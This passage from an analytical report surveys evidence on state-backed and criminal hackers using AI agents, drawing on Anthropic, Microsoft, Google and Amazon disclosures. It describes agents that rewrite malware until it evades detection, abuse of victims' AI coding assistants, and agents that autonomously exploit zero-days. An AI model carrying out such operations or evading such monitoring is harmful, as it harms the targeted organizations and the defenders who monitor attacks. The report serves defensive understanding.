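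Anthropic called the campaign a "fundamental shift" in how advanced attackers use AI. But it also found that the group relied overwhelmingly on standard, freely available hacking tools, and that its own programming "focused on integration rather than novel capabilities". So the techniques weren't new, probably not even to the group, since a state could have given the same work to a larger team. The execution was new, because Claude read the results of each step and chose the next one, working on several targets at once and, at its busiest, carrying out several operations per second.

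Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, has argued that what matters is that the attacks worked. He is clearly right as far as the victims are concerned, since stolen files do them the same harm whether the tools were old or new. His argument is a weaker reply to DeGrippo and Microsoft, who never claimed that old techniques don't work. The attackers also succeeded against a handful of 30 targets, which isn't obviously better than a competent human team would have managed.

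Critics also doubted the evidence. Companies that expose a hacking group usually publish traces such as server addresses and fingerprints of malicious files, so that others can search their own networks and check the company's claims. Anthropic published no such traces and didn't explain how it had connected the group to the Chinese state, although SecureWorld's *Anthropic: China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Automate Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) describes Anthropic's confidence in the link as "high". Anthropic had the attackers' own requests, the same kind of direct evidence as in the 2024 study, but outsiders can't check most of its account.

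### North Korea's groups

Microsoft's evidence on North Korea is less dramatic but covers more groups. In March 2026 Microsoft reported that attackers still mostly used AI to produce text, code or media, and chose the targets themselves. It had seen them experiment with agents, but not on a large scale, because agents were still too unreliable. The report focused on two North Korean groups that use AI quite differently.

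Jasper Sleet is Microsoft's name for North Koreans who get hired as remote IT workers under false identities. They use AI to write résumés, put their faces on stolen identity documents and disguise their voices in interviews. Once hired, they use it to answer emails and do the job. Greg Schlomer, a Microsoft analyst, told DeGrippo on the March 11 episode of The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast that there were thousands of these operators. He said they don't need to get around any safeguards to produce a résumé or cover letter, because the models are meant for such tasks. In this respect they use AI almost exactly as DeGrippo's "you or I" would. The main gain is volume, since inventing a believable applicant used to be slow. But AI also gives a new ability to workers who could not hold an English-speaking job without it.

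Coral Sleet uses AI more for engineering. It has AI coding tools write and rewrite its malware, and it uses agents to help build fake company websites, set up servers and test new malware quickly. DeGrippo's other guest, named on the show only as Vlad H., had tracked the group for about three years and found its methods fairly consistent. In the previous six months or less, the group had started trying things he had never seen it do, which he attributed to AI. This is decent evidence of something new to the group, because he was comparing it with its own past, although groups can also improve by hiring better people.

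Microsoft's report also gave some evidence against DeGrippo's earlier warning that nobody can tell AI-written code from a human's. Coral Sleet's code contained emoji marking success or failure and conversational comments explaining the programmer's reasoning, which suggested that AI had written it. A careful attacker could delete these signs, so they will mostly help Microsoft identify AI-written code from careless attackers.

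On the podcast, Vlad H. was certain that attackers were using malware written entirely by AI, but the report more cautiously described AI as typically speeding up a process that a human still directed. Both can be true if a person directs the work and AI writes all the code.

Schlomer predicted that AI would "level that playing field", with weaker North Korean groups starting to show better malware and more precise targeting. When DeGrippo asked whether the past two months looked materially different from two years earlier, he said "we're just at the start of it" and told her to ask again in six months.

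In an update on October 29, Microsoft ranked the groups on a four-stage scale of AI adoption, according to IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026). Jasper Sleet, Coral Sleet and Jade Sleet were at the top stage, with AI built into their whole workflow. Four others were one stage below, Emerald Sleet was two below, and no group was still at the lowest stage.

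Jade Sleet's position is surprising because in March Schlomer named it among the bureaucratic groups that probably couldn't adopt AI quickly. Emerald Sleet's is surprising too, because it was one of the five groups in the 2024 study and now trails the rest. Microsoft may be underestimating it, because TechRadar's *Experts warn North Korean hackers are increasingly using AI* reported in August that the group, also known as Kimsuky, used local AI tools to avoid monitoring.

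The update's best evidence of speed was a set of more than 100 lure files from Onyx Sleet, which had produced dozens at a time within minutes, with details specific to each target. Sapphire Sleet may have gained a new ability, since its malware in an August attack was much better than its earlier tools, but Microsoft said only that AI had "likely" played a part. Microsoft judged that people still directed all these operations.

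Another North Korean case comes closer to being new to the world. Reddy (2026), in *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware*, reports Google's finding that a suspected North Korean group had abused the AI coding assistants of cryptocurrency organizations in North America and Europe to distribute malware. Nobody could have done this before such assistants existed. But DeGrippo's claim was about attackers using AI as a tool, and in this case they exploited their victims' AI as a weakness.

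### What agents did in 2026

By November, Microsoft was seeing much more use of agents than it had in March. ARTEX, a Chinese researcher's free tool meant for testing an organization's defenses, came out in July. Its agents pursue whatever goal the user sets. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups that had abused it, including the Chinese state-backed groups Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon, and North Korea's Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet.

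Greig (2026), in *Microsoft: China's Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex*, quotes Microsoft as saying that ARTEX can go from reconnaissance to lasting, privileged access "in a matter of minutes". This fits the statement in Microsoft's 2026 *Digital Defense Report* that the security cycle has shrunk from days to minutes, but it describes what the tool can do, and a typical attack may be much slower.

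Microsoft also said that Chinese state-backed attackers had used ARTEX against ConnectWise, a maker of IT management software. According to Bureau of AI's *Microsoft said Chinese and North Korean state hackers, including Salt Typhoon*, that attack led to attempts to sign in to the Microsoft 365 systems of more than 2,250 organizations. The figure doesn't show how many attempts succeeded.

Microsoft's view of whether AI gives attackers new capabilities had hardly changed since 2024. It wrote that ARTEX "does not introduce new attack techniques" and that the six groups used it to "accelerate their existing workflows". Microsoft's *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026), published on December 1, also described how AI-assisted attacks had accelerated break-ins on Linux servers. Salt Typhoon didn't need ARTEX to become dangerous, as US agencies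 believe it breached at least nine telecommunications companies in 2024.

A Russian case gives a better idea of what agents can add to an already strong group. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a spying operation against more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic considered its evidence consistent with public reports linking the attacker to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state-backed group. Among other things, the attacker stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system.

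The attacker's agents monitored whether security products were detecting its malware, and rewrote any detected malware until it went undetected. Attackers have always changed their malware after getting caught, but this took skilled people and time, and defenders relied on the delay. Automation is a new way to do this, and it removes one of the main burdens that defenders could impose on attackers. Anthropic said only that attackers could now outpace defenders "at least in theory". It also published technical traces, which it had not done for GTG-1002.

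Criminals achieved similar speeds. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft gang, took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens covering over 40 companies in about 34 hours, and Anthropic found that AI agents did nearly all the work. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes another attacker who was also after money.

In November, Google found that both state-backed groups and criminals were adopting systems of several cooperating agents, according to *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026). *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one such system exploited software flaws with no human input. Fixes for those flaws already existed, so installing them promptly would have stopped the attacks.

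These cases don't support Hassold's prediction that state-backed groups would invest more in AI than criminals. AI may instead be reducing states' advantage over other attackers. Anthropic wrote that a hacktivist (someone who hacks for political reasons), several criminals and a state spy had each run campaigns that would have taken many skilled operators a year earlier. States could already afford such teams and the others mostly couldn't, so the others gained more. However, Anthropic had picked its most notable cases, and they don't show what a typical criminal can do.

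### Has a state-backed group used a zero-day found by AI?

Attackers have used AI to find and exploit zero-days, but nobody has firmly tied such an attack to a state. In May 2026 Google reported the first known case of a threat actor developing a zero-day exploit with AI, according to Rowe (2026), in *Google Reports a First*. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. Amazon and Anthropic have described three other cases in more detail:

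| Case | What AI did | Result | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asian universities | Found a flaw and exploited it | Agents could write files to a server | Unidentified, probably linked to China |
| GTG-10007 | Searched security products and network devices for flaws | Several flaws confirmed in the group's own lab, many more possible ones | Chinese speakers, including two students |
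| GTG-50029 | Helped develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw | Administrator access to at least four websites | A lone French-speaking hacktivist |

The university case is the closest to a state-backed attack. In September, Amazon's investigators found an unprotected server running Cairn, another free AI attack tool, and could read the operator's instructions and what the agents had done. *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) describes how much of what the agents tried failed. One attempt failed after 148 actions over 16 hours. In another, the agents spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 login combinations without success.

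On one target, though, the agents found a flaw in MONAI Label, a free program for labeling medical images. They went from mapping the program to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes. The whole operation took about 48 hours, although the 11 minutes made the headlines.

IANS's *AI agents linked to China exploited Medical Software Zero-Day* (2026) reports that Amazon was highly confident that the flaw was a zero-day because it found no fix, warning or earlier mention of it. Constantin's *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (2026) reports that the flaw is now on a list kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Amazon was only moderately confident in the link to China, which it based partly on the language of the instructions and the server's time zone. Both clues would fit a Chinese student or criminal as well as a government spy.

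Anthropic called the GTG-10007 operation espionage. The group's agents collected material of interest to Chinese intelligence, and the group took citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. But it concentrated its hands-on break-ins on victims inside China, which would be odd for a foreign spying unit, and one member was applying for jobs at a security company. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes the exploit work as run by two undergraduates, though Anthropic said only that two of the operators were students. At government organizations in several countries, the group tried to exploit the kinds of devices it had studied, but Anthropic didn't report that any of the new flaws had led to a successful break-in.

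Of the three, the hacktivist is the clearest example of someone using AI to turn an unknown flaw into successful attacks, and that person acted alone with no known state backing. Producing zero-day exploits may well be a new ability for a hacktivist or a student. Major intelligence services have produced them for decades, so AI would mainly give them more exploits at a lower cost.

### What the models can do

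The best models can do more than attackers have been seen doing with them. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, Anthropic (July 2026) reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures that would withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Each bit of key strength doubles an attacker's work, so going from 128 bits to 64, for example, cuts the work by a factor of about 18 billion billion.

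This was defensive research on a scheme that nobody had deployed, so it isn't evidence of what any state has done. But it counts strongly against Hassold's argument that AI is only as good as the material it learned from, because the model can't have copied an attack that the experts had missed. It may have combined known mathematics in a new way, but human cryptographers do that too.

The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, which an intelligence service could easily afford, but getting hold of such a model is harder. In the hacking cases it disclosed in September, Anthropic found attackers using only its less powerful models. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, but all of them failed.
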